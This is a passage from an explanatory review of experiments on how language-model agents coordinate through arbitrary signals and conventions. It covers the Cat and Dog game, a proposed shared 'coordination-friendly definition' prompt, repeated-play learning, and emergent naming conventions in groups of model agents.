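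Qwen3-14B's choice is harder to defend, because removing the wall is better than ending the game whatever the lights mean. Suppose Bob names the animal he can see with probability r and otherwise names the wrong one. Removing the wall is then worth 20r − 15, which exceeds the 1 from ending the game when r is above 0.8. Ending the game is better only if Alice thinks Bob has more than a 20% chance of misnaming an animal in plain view, and calling the lights red and blue gives her no reason to think that.

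The German version measured how often each model chose each move. It did not pair an Alice who reads English with a Bob who reads German, so it provides no evidence about whether translation reverses a reading in practice.

### A partner that is a copy

If a model tends to read a label one way, it should be able to use that reading to coordinate with a copy of itself. Hayler and colleagues tested this by adding a statement to the prompt that both players were identical instances of the same language model in different roles.

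With the new prompt, GPT-5.2 removed the wall in only about 5 per cent of cases, down from about 75 per cent. Otherwise it turned the light on regardless of which animal it saw. When the light is always on, Bob scores an average of 0 if he always guesses and 0.5 if he always stops. Giving up the wall could have raised the score from 5 to 10 if GPT-5.2 had turned the light on for only one animal and had used the same reading as Bob.

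The smaller models also became less cautious. Qwen3-14B and OLMo had removed the wall more than 95 per cent of the time when they saw a dog, but now did so about half the time. In Bob's role, they guessed more often instead of stopping.

These results seem to conflict with those of Sinishaw and colleagues, who also told models that they were playing a copy. Gemini 3.5 Flash reached the best joint outcome in five of their seven kinds of two-player game. However, copies can't succeed in Cat and Dog just by giving the same answer, because their roles differ. An Alice who sees a cat must also consider what she would have done if she had seen a dog, since the light means "cat" only if she would have left it off for a dog.

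Knowing that Bob is a copy therefore makes a shared reading more likely only if the model has a stable reading. Gemini 3 Pro had one, at least in its games with itself. Hayler and colleagues conclude that other models behaved as though they had one when they did not.

### Longer reasoning and newer models

To find the problem, Alice has to notice only that the opposite code works equally well, but the evidence is mixed on whether more reasoning helps. With more reasoning, GPT-5 mini's average fell from 3.23 at the low setting to 0.97 at medium and 0.86 at high. Hayler and colleagues report that more reasoning made smaller models more likely to invent a shared convention and assume that their partner would follow it. They say the same of Grok 4.1 Fast, but its averages of 1.20, −0.75 and 0.41 show no clear trend, since each has a standard error of about 1.

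For three newer models, Hayler and colleagues measured how often Alice removed the wall:

| Model | Low reasoning | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 6% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 13% | 74% |
| Grok 4.5 | 26% | 46% | 49% |

Claude Opus 5 changed most between the low and high settings. At the low setting it always used the bulb, and at the high setting it removed the wall in about three quarters of cases. GPT-5.6 Sol hardly changed, and it removed the wall far less often than the older GPT-5.2.

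These percentages measure how often a model used the bulb, not how well it did. A model that uses the bulb 90 per cent of the time does well if its partners share its reading, but badly if the light is always on. The figures for the newer models combine both kinds of signal. GPT-5.6 Sol gave up the safe option more readily than GPT-5.2, but the figures don't measure how this affected its score. Giving up the safe option would raise its score on average only if more than three quarters of its partners shared its reading and were willing to guess.

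Other research also gives little reason to expect longer reasoning to help consistently. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) tested models on theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe or intend. More reasoning effort made no significant difference on two of the simpler question sets, ToMBench and ToMATO, and long reasoning hurt performance on more complex questions. In Cat and Dog, Claude Opus 5 is a clear exception, so reasoning can help there, but not reliably.

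### Possible causes

If Alice avoids the wall, she may be making one of several mistakes. She may not see that the opposite reading works equally well. She may see this but overestimate the chance that Bob will choose her reading. Or she may judge the chance correctly and still avoid the wall because she dislikes a certain loss of 5.

Hayler and colleagues consider all three. They found that models often called their own reading the natural one, and that both text and code agents were strongly averse to the penalty attached to the wall. But they say their experiments do not isolate the causes. Alice will make the same move whether she has never thought of the opposite code or wrongly expects Bob to reject it.

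The models' written reasoning helps explain individual choices. Gemini 3 Pro recognised that neither reading was better, so overlooking the alternative doesn't explain its decision to signal. It may have misjudged its partner or given too much weight to the cost of the wall. GPT-5.2 wrote of a natural convention, so it may have missed the alternative or been too confident that Alice would reject it. In both cases, the written reasons may not have determined the choice. Hayler and colleagues found that explanations from open models closely matched the longer reasoning that preceded them, but two texts by the same model can agree even if neither gives the actual reason for its choice.

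Models probably have some ability to think about their partners. Ballestero and colleagues found that models' written reasoning suited the task both when they had to match another player and when they had to differ. But those tasks had no safe option, so a model could do well by finding a likely answer, without deciding whether that answer was likely enough to justify giving up a guaranteed payoff.

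The penalty for removing the wall could matter because the rules list it as an immediate reward of −5, while the bulb has no immediate penalty. The reward of 10 that makes removing the wall worthwhile comes only on Bob's turn, so if Alice considered only her own move, she would rank the wall last. This differs slightly from loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than gains of the same size. Economists measure loss aversion with a number λ, which is 1 if losses and gains count equally and 2 if losses count double.

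Suppose Alice treats the 5 as a separate loss. The wall is then worth 10 − 5λ to her. If she thinks both readings are equally likely, the bulb is worth 5 − 5λ, because it brings a gain of 10 half the time and a loss of 10 half the time. The wall is better by 5 whatever λ is, because loss aversion lowers the value of both options equally.

If she is fairly optimistic about Bob, loss aversion can tip the balance. Her break-even probability becomes

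1 − λ / (2(1 + λ)),

which is 0.75 when λ is 1 and about 0.67 when λ is 2. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) estimated λ at between 0.88 and 1.59 for the models it tested. Even the highest of these values lowers the threshold only to 0.69. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found values of about 1 for versions of Qwen3 that reason before answering. If Alice instead counts the wall as a single gain of 5, loss aversion makes her more cautious, because only the bulb can then lead to a loss.

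Models don't seem to dislike certainty in general either. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, most models chose a sure option over a gamble with the same expected value. Those models were given the odds, whereas Alice has to estimate them by thinking about Bob. The experiments also don't rule out a narrower aversion to an immediate loss that makes a later gain possible.

That aversion cannot explain every failure. In Tiny Hanabi Fixed, the safe option gives a payoff of 8 with nothing deducted, yet text agents still gave it up and scored 0 in about a fifth of games. The three mistakes also don't explain why Alice would leave the light on for both animals. If she thinks Bob shares her reading, she should vary the light with the animal, and if she doesn't, she should remove the wall, so in either case she is not acting consistently with her belief.

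Two small changes to the game could separate the other causes. First, experimenters could tell Alice that 60 per cent of Bobs read "on" as cat and that all of them will guess, so she doesn't have to judge her partner. If she still used the bulb, misjudging Bob could not be the reason. They could then describe the wall as a guaranteed total of 5, instead of a cost of 5 followed by a gain of 10, which would show whether the stated cost was putting her off.

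## Shared instructions and repeated play as remedies

Models often lose points in Cat and Dog because they assume their own reading is the natural one and overlook how well the opposite would work. A developer could tell them to check for this. Developers who have never met could give their agents the same advice, as long as it isn't about a particular game. Agents that meet more than once can also learn what a signal means from what happens after it.

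### The coordination-friendly definition

Hu and colleagues proposed Other-Play as a training method that developers could agree on before knowing which games their agents would face. Hayler and colleagues propose a counterpart for language models called the coordination-friendly definition (CFD), a short text of general coordination principles that every developer adds to the prompt. They compare it to the written constitutions that some developers use to make models follow safety standards.

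Their hand-written CFD tells agents to avoid actions that assume an arbitrary convention. Agents are to ask whether a different, equivalent signalling convention could replace the one the action relies on, and whether the players could swap the roles it assigns them. In Cat and Dog, "on means dog" would work as well as "on means cat", so Alice should leave the bulb alone and remove the wall.

The question about roles matters in games where one player has to go first. In one of these, two agents swap ends of a tunnel that has room for only one in the middle. A program written by Claude Opus 4.5 makes the agent heading right wait, and a program written by GPT-5.2 makes the agent heading left wait. If Claude's program controls the agent heading right and GPT-5.2's controls the other, both wait, much like the two Waymo cars.

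The text also warns that most actions rely on some convention, and leaves the agent to judge whether that convention is arbitrary or essential.

### Searching for a better text

Hayler and colleagues also had language models search for a CFD. The search used Cat and Dog and a game in which two agents cross a fragile bridge. It began with five one-sentence definitions and ran for 20 steps, each of which went as follows:

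1. The search picks one of the surviving definitions, and GPT-5.4 adds, removes or rewords a point. Occasionally it writes a new definition from scratch.
2. Grok 4.1 Fast has already written a set of programs without seeing any definition. A language model acting as a critic revises each program until it complies with the new text, up to four times.
3. The revised programs play each other in one of the two games. The new definition goes forward only if they score higher than the same programs revised under the old one.
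4. A larger set of programs then plays both games. The new definition survives unless another does at least as well in both games and better in one.

The search puts the scores from the two games on a common scale and returns the surviving definition with the best average. Starting from the same programs each time keeps a definition from winning just because its programs had better first drafts. Showing the models examples of failed coordination didn't help, because the definitions they then proposed were often too specific.

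The winning text is a single sentence, about a third as long as the hand-written one. It recommends actions that remain reasonable under several plausible interpretations by the partner, and warns against actions that work only if the partner infers one unstated reason. When Grok 4.1 Fast played as a text agent with a copy of itself, it did better with this text than with the hand-written one. Programs written by different models also gained modestly. Pairs of programs written by the same model did not gain for models other than Grok, and neither CFD helped text agents in the small version of Hanabi.

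### What the hand-written text achieved

In Cat and Dog, the hand-written CFD nearly removed the problem. Programs by different models averaged 4.46 with it and −0.51 without it. The average fell short of 5 partly because a few programs still used the bulb. The self-play scores imply that these included two of Grok's six programs and one of DeepSeek's. Text agents settled on the wall. When Hayler and colleagues tested Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.2 in every pairing, all 80 games ended with a score of 5.

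The CFD also changed the effect of longer reasoning. GPT-5 mini did worse at higher reasoning settings without it, but with it the average rose slightly, from 4.47 at the low setting to 4.92 at the high one.

The gains were smaller elsewhere. The table gives the average score between programs by different models:

| Game | Without the CFD | With the CFD |
|---|---|---|
| Cat and Dog | −0.51 | 4.46 |
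| Tiny Hanabi, original | 6.48 | 6.55 |
| Tiny Hanabi Fixed | 9.53 | 7.10 |
| Tunnel | −21.83 | −15.96 |
| Bridge | −146.85 | −93.43 |

The tunnel and bridge scores vary too much between programs for the improvements to be reliable. A bridge collapse loses 1,000 points, so a few accidents largely determine the average bridge score. In the lever game with the red arrow, however, the CFD led programs to consistently choose the lever worth 1.01. The text doesn't mention payoffs, but choosing the lever with the highest payoff isn't arbitrary.

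Hayler and colleagues also publish failure rates, but those for same-model pairs with the CFD must be wrong. Claude's programs reportedly failed in 83 per cent of Cat and Dog games, where a failure means a score of 0 or less. At that rate they could average at most 1.7, but they averaged exactly 5. The published rates with the CFD are almost identical to those without it, so they may be a copying error.

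Worked examples were a less reliable substitute. Hayler and colleagues gave Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.2 descriptions of three other games, each with a sample of good play, and left them to infer the principle. One sample showed players taking the safe option in Tiny Hanabi Fixed. Different models playing together then averaged 4.8 in Cat and Dog, up from 2.9 and close to 5, but some of those points came from lucky guesses that scored 10. The published averages imply that Bob guessed wrong in 12 of 80 games without help, in 6 with the examples and in none with the CFD. With only five games per arrangement of roles, the difference between 12 and 6 could be due to chance.

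### Giving up a reading that worked

In Tiny Hanabi Fixed, the programs already shared the convention that A meant card 1 and C meant card 2. The CFD led some of them to abandon it, and the average score between different models fell from 9.53 to 7.10.

If every program had taken the safe option, the average would have been 8. It fell below 8 because some programs became cautious while others kept signalling. For example, five of Grok's six programs still used the reading, and the sixth took the safe option. The pair that included the sixth must have averaged 4, since the other two pairs scored 10 and the overall average was 8. The cautious program gets 8 as Alice, but it gets 0 as Bob if it has no rule for interpreting A and C. GPT-5.2 had avoided this without the CFD by writing a program with a cautious Alice and a Bob who could still read the signals.

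Text agents lost less, because they had not been using the reading reliably. Grok 4.1 Fast's average with a copy of itself barely changed, from 7.80 to 7.78, and its failures fell from 21 to 3 per cent of games. GPT-5.2's average fell from 7.88 to 7.20.

An agent that gives up this reading is following its instructions. The answer to the question about signalling is yes, because "A for 2 and C for 1" is a different convention with the same payoffs. The answer would also be yes for nearly every word in English. The hand-written text is therefore close to the label-free setting of Other-Play, and only the note about arbitrary and essential conventions allows the use of labels.

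### Telling useful readings from arbitrary ones

A better instruction would have to distinguish Tiny Hanabi Fixed from Cat and Dog, which have almost the same payoffs. In principle, the break-even probability does this. It is 0.8 in Tiny Hanabi Fixed, where programs by different models failed in only 3 per cent of games, and 0.75 in Cat and Dog, where they failed about half the time. An agent that knew these failure rates would signal in the first game and remove the wall in the second.

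Agents don't have the rates, and asking them whether a reading is natural is not enough. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 gave opposite readings, and each justified its own as the usual one.

An agent might do better to list the rules a partner could plausibly use and count how many give the same reading. In Tiny Hanabi Fixed, the order of the rules, the alphabet and the size of the numbers all pair A with 1. In Cat and Dog, the usual phrase "on or off" pairs "on" with the cat, while binary digits pair it with the dog. The learned CFD suggests a similar approach because it refers to plausible interpretations, and few partners would find "A for 2" plausible. Nobody has tested an instruction to count the rules, and an agent that can think of only one would still be too confident.

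### Whether developers would adopt the same text

Hayler and colleagues assume that independent developers can agree on a CFD, and they keep theirs simple so that it suits different kinds of agent. In Cat and Dog, a developer benefits from using the CFD even if no one else does. An Alice who follows it gets 5 with any Bob who names the animal he sees. A Bob who follows it stops when he sees only a bulb and gets 0.5, which is better than the average of −0.51 between programs without the CFD. In Tiny Hanabi Fixed, by contrast, partial adoption causes the mismatches that pull the average below 8.

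A developer whose agents mostly meet their own copies has less reason to join. Gemini 3 Pro's programs scored 10 with each other in Cat and Dog and −1.63 with other models' programs. With the CFD, those averages were 5 and 4.72. If a share s of Gemini's partners are its own programs, it does better without the CFD when

10s − 1.63(1 − s) > 5s + 4.72(1 − s),

which is when s is above about 0.56. A company that sells teams of identical agents could easily be in that position, although it could also give its agents a private code for use among themselves.

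Two CFDs already exist, and they can recommend different actions. Developers would therefore need to agree on the wording as well as the idea, or at least on texts that lead to the same choices.

### Ten rounds with the same partner

The CFD restrains agents that cannot check a reading, but agents that play several rounds and see the results can check it. Ad-Hoc Conventions is Cat and Dog played ten times with the same partner. A blue or a red lever replaces the animals, and a square or a circle replaces the light. The payoffs are the same, so players get 50 in total if they reveal the correct lever in every round and 100 if they always signal successfully.

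Suppose Alice signals from the start and Bob guesses wrong in the first round. They lose 10, but Bob then sees which lever was correct and can reverse his reading of her signal. If Alice keeps using the same code, they earn 10 in each of the remaining nine rounds and finish with 80. If Bob instead stops in the first round, they earn 0.5, he learns the code without risk, and they finish with 90.5. Both totals are well above 50, so Alice should signal even if she is sure that Bob will misread her at first.

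Code agents mostly didn't play this way. Three of the common strategies were incompatible:

| Program by | Square | Circle | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | blue | red | order in the prompt |
| Gemini 3 Pro | red | blue | alphabetical order |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | same lever as last time | the other lever | change from the previous round |

According to Grok's explanation, its program can ignore the history if the convention holds. When the convention doesn't hold, a program that ignores the history repeats its mistake. Judging from Claude's figures, two of its three pairs of programs scored 100 and the third scored −100, which requires ten wrong guesses in a row. Programs averaged 96 when paired with themselves but only 25 when paired with other models' programs, half what they would have earned by always revealing the lever.

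Text agents see the history before every move and can respond to it. Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 95.8 when paired with a copy of itself, and GPT-5.2 averaged 82.7 when paired with a copy of itself. The same pairings had averaged −0.75 and 4.50 in a single round of Cat and Dog, so repetition greatly helped both models. Hayler and colleagues did not pair text agents from different companies in this game.

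With the CFD, both text agents always revealed the lever and scored exactly 50. Because the first signal is arbitrary, they never sent one, and Bob had nothing to learn from. The published failure rates don't reflect this problem, because a total counts as a failure only if it is 49.5 or less, so always taking the safe option looks like perfect coordination. Hayler and colleagues acknowledge the problem, which they call under-coordination, but prefer it to the heavy losses from incompatible conventions. They note that off-belief learning would have the same fault.

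One remedy would be for agents to stop treating a convention as arbitrary once they have used it successfully. Lewis thought that precedent could make one of several equally good solutions stand out, and a CFD could include the same principle. The CFD would also have to let agents try an arbitrary signal when enough rounds remain to recover from a mistake.

### Scrambled signals

In a harder version, Alice presses one of two buttons named after fruits, and Bob sees a square or a circle. A hidden rule, fixed for all ten rounds, links each button to a shape. Alice doesn't see the shape and Bob doesn't see the button, so he can't use any ordering of the labels to work out what the first shape means.

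The table gives the average totals for both versions:

| Agents | Ordinary signals | with the CFD | Scrambled signals | with the CFD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code agents, program with itself | 96.3 | 63.1 | 73.4 | 65.3 |
| Code agents, different models | 25.5 | 36.2 | 51.2 | 43.7 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, text agent with a copy | 95.8 | 50.0 | 82.0 | 49.6 |
| GPT-5.2, text agent with a copy | 82.7 | 50.0 | 77.0 | 49.9 |

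Programs written by different models scored twice as much when the signals were scrambled. The average for ordinary signals has a standard error of 14, so the difference may be partly luck, but it has a plausible explanation. When the labels were familiar, the models tended to write programs that fixed a code in advance and ignored the results. Scrambling the signals removed that option, so the models had to write programs that learn.

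Learning also requires a shared procedure. In Gemini's program, Alice presses the button that stands for the correct lever from the first round, while Bob stops once and then works out the code. Paired with another copy of itself, this program earned 90.5 every time. In Grok's program, Alice presses the buttons in a set order for two rounds, whatever the correct lever is, so that Bob can match buttons to shapes. If Gemini's Bob is paired with Grok's Alice, he mistakes her first press for a real signal. Half the time it points to the wrong lever, so he learns the code backwards.

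### Who stays and who follows

In Permuted Levers, players must rely on feedback alone to coordinate. Two players each choose one of five levers for ten rounds and score 1 whenever they choose the same one. Each sees the levers under a private numbering that doesn't change during the game. After each round, both see which lever the other chose, so they can find it again without a common name for it. Crawford and Haller's players, who also lack common labels, are in much the same position.

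Players who pick at random until they match, then stay put, can expect

10 − (0.8 + 0.8² + … + 0.8¹⁰) = 6.4.

They can do better by choosing only between the two levers they picked in the first round. If each tosses a coin to decide whether to stay or switch to the other's lever, they have a 50% chance of matching in each later round and average about 8.4.

Gemini 3 Pro's programs averaged between 6.4 and 6.5 without the CFD and 8.4 with it. These averages closely fit the two plans. The CFD would encourage a switch from one plan to the other, because it rules out arbitrary roles and a coin toss assigns roles without a convention. The CFD therefore improved coordination here, where there was no safe option to fall back on. The other models gained less, and the average between different models rose only from 5.5 to 5.9.

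A fixed rule can fail badly when both players use it. One program by Claude Opus 4.5 starts with its own lever 1, then switches to its partner's lever if that lever has a higher number than its own last choice, and otherwise stays. If two copies start on different levers, each sees a number above 1, so they swap levers. Each then sees the other on lever 1, so both stay and never match. Claude's programs averaged 2.3 with copies of themselves but 9.2 with one another. A pair would also score 9.2 if one player always stayed and the other always followed. This reverses the usual pattern, in which agents do best with copies of themselves.

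### Predicting a partner without adapting

Agents also have to act on what they have learned, which GPT-4, an older model, failed to do in one repeated game. In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 play ten rounds with a simple program. Matching on one option gave GPT-4 10 points and the program 7, while matching on the other gave GPT-4 7 and the program 10. The program alternated between the options, as people often do in this game, but GPT-4 kept choosing the one that gave it 10 points, so the two matched only half the time. Changing the letters that labelled the options made no difference, nor did replacing points with dollars or coins.

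When Akata and colleagues asked GPT-4 to predict its alternating partner's next move, it was right from the fifth round onwards. When they asked it to predict before choosing its own move, GPT-4 began to alternate as well. They then had 195 people play against GPT-4, and the pairs coordinated more often when the model made a prediction before choosing. GPT-4 had therefore failed to coordinate because it didn't use its prediction, not because of the labels or a failure to understand its partner. A short instruction to predict before choosing corrected this without recommending any particular convention.

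### Conventions in groups

Repeated play can also spread a convention through a group whose members keep changing partners. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, tested this with the naming game. In each trial, 24 copies of one model met in random pairs, and both members of a pair chose a letter from a list of ten. They gained 100 points for a match and lost 50 for a mismatch. Each agent saw its last five encounters but was not told that it belonged to a group. The letters appeared in a new random order every time, so always choosing the first one did not help agents match.

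Three of the four models reached a common letter by about the fifteenth round, and Llama 2, the oldest, took longer. Groups of up to 200 also agreed. In a version with two letters, agents repeated their letter after 99.4 per cent of matches and switched after 97.3 per cent of mismatches. If two fixed partners followed this rule, they would swap letters forever after a mismatch, as in Permuted Levers, but here the next partner is usually someone else, who may have a different history.

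Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, doubt that such conventions are spontaneous. They showed the rules to 14 models, most of which recognised a coordination game and knew that a player should repeat a successful choice. Many also predicted that the group would settle on one option. The models may therefore be repeating what they have read about such experiments. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) answers that agents still have to adapt to the letters they encounter, and that the favoured letter varies between models. Repeating a successful choice helps agents coordinate wherever they learned to do it, provided their partners learned it too.

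A shared message format can also help a group agree. In *SIGN*, Zhang and Woisetschläger (2026) had groups of 12 or 24 agents choose among 12 names over 300 rounds. Some wrote freely, and others had to put the name into a fixed template. With 12 agents and a memory of ten encounters, agreement was 0.64 with the template and 0.33 without. The "5.8×" improvement they report compares the template with agents that wrote freely and had no memory, so the template accounts for a factor of about two. They tested one small model with three runs per setting. Like a CFD, the template is something developers could agree on without choosing a name in advance.

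### Whether label preferences decide the winner

Groups of copies favour some labels over others. When Ashery and colleagues let agents choose from the whole alphabet, the groups always settled on A, because individual agents overwhelmingly chose it from the start. If learning from results could make up for a lack of shared meaning, any label might have won.

Groups also developed preferences that their members didn't show at first. Llama 3.1 chose Q and M almost equally often in its first encounter, but by the third it chose M 56 per cent of the time, and groups tended to settle on M. This happened because the model treated mirror-image histories differently. After playing M against Q and then Q against M, it chose M with probability 0.85. After playing Q against M and then M against Q, it chose Q with probability only 0.45. Label preferences can therefore affect how agents learn, even when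 they don't affect the first choice.

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, measured this for 11 pairs of words and four models. They extracted each model's probability of choosing either word after every possible history of up to five encounters, then used those probabilities to simulate groups of any size. Interaction could strengthen or reverse the preference of single agents, or create one where they had none. For "her" and "his", single agents of all four models behaved almost alike, but groups of Qwen and Phi agents converged on "her" and groups of GPT-4o and Llama agents converged on "his".

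Larger groups were more predictable. GPT-4o showed no initial preference between "White" and "African", yet its groups settled on "African" 60 per cent of the time with 3 agents, 72 per cent with 10, 98 per cent with 100 and practically always with 1,000. The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. Luck in the first few encounters can determine which word a small group settles on, but it averages out in a large one.

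*In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) points out that in some cases the losing word would also have been stable if a large group had ever settled on it. For Lewis, a convention needs an alternative that would work as well. Such an alternative exists here, but agents that start without a history never settle on it.

Precedent doesn't always protect an established convention. Ashery and colleagues added agents that always used the other letter, and found that converting the rest took between 2 and 67 per cent of the group. Conventions on the less favoured letter were easier to overturn, and Llama 3.1 groups abandoned them with no such agents present. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), two models switched when 20 per cent of agents held out for another name, five needed 30 per cent or more, and two never switched. An earlier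 experiment with people put the threshold at 25 per cent.

Each of these groups consisted of copies of a single model, whereas zero-shot coordination concerns agents from different developers. In *Who Is the Influencer?*, Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) mixed three models of different strength from the same family. They gave each model a meaningless string, such as "fmhja", as its label, and filled each agent's memory with its own model's label at the start. The strongest model's label won most often in all seven families, and won 78 per cent of the time in the Gemma 4 family. When the models came from different families but were about the same size, no label had a clear advantage.

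Minegishi and colleagues attribute this to how strongly each model follows the majority in its own memory. A stronger model keeps repeating the label it has seen most, so it changes more slowly than its partners, which eventually adopt its label. The labels are meaningless strings, so meaning plays no part. Which convention wins can therefore depend on how readily each agent switches labels as well as on which labels it prefers. Readiness to switch also mattered in Permuted Levers, when one player stayed and the other followed.

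Outside the laboratory, agents' choice of wording seems to depend more on precedent than on built-in preference. *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (2026) examined 17 pairs of competing wordings, such as "relay" and "bridge", on pages that AI agents had written. An agent's first use of a wording mostly followed what was already on the page. The part of the choice that didn't depend on earlier wording averaged 9 per cent for newly coined names, 23 per cent for near-synonyms and 28 per cent for habits of writing. The records don't show what each agent had read, so the evidence for copying is indirect.

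No experiment has yet given a weaker model the label that all the models prefer and a stronger model a label they tend to avoid. Such an experiment would show whether a shared sense of the natural label can still decide the outcome when the partner with the other label is more persistent.
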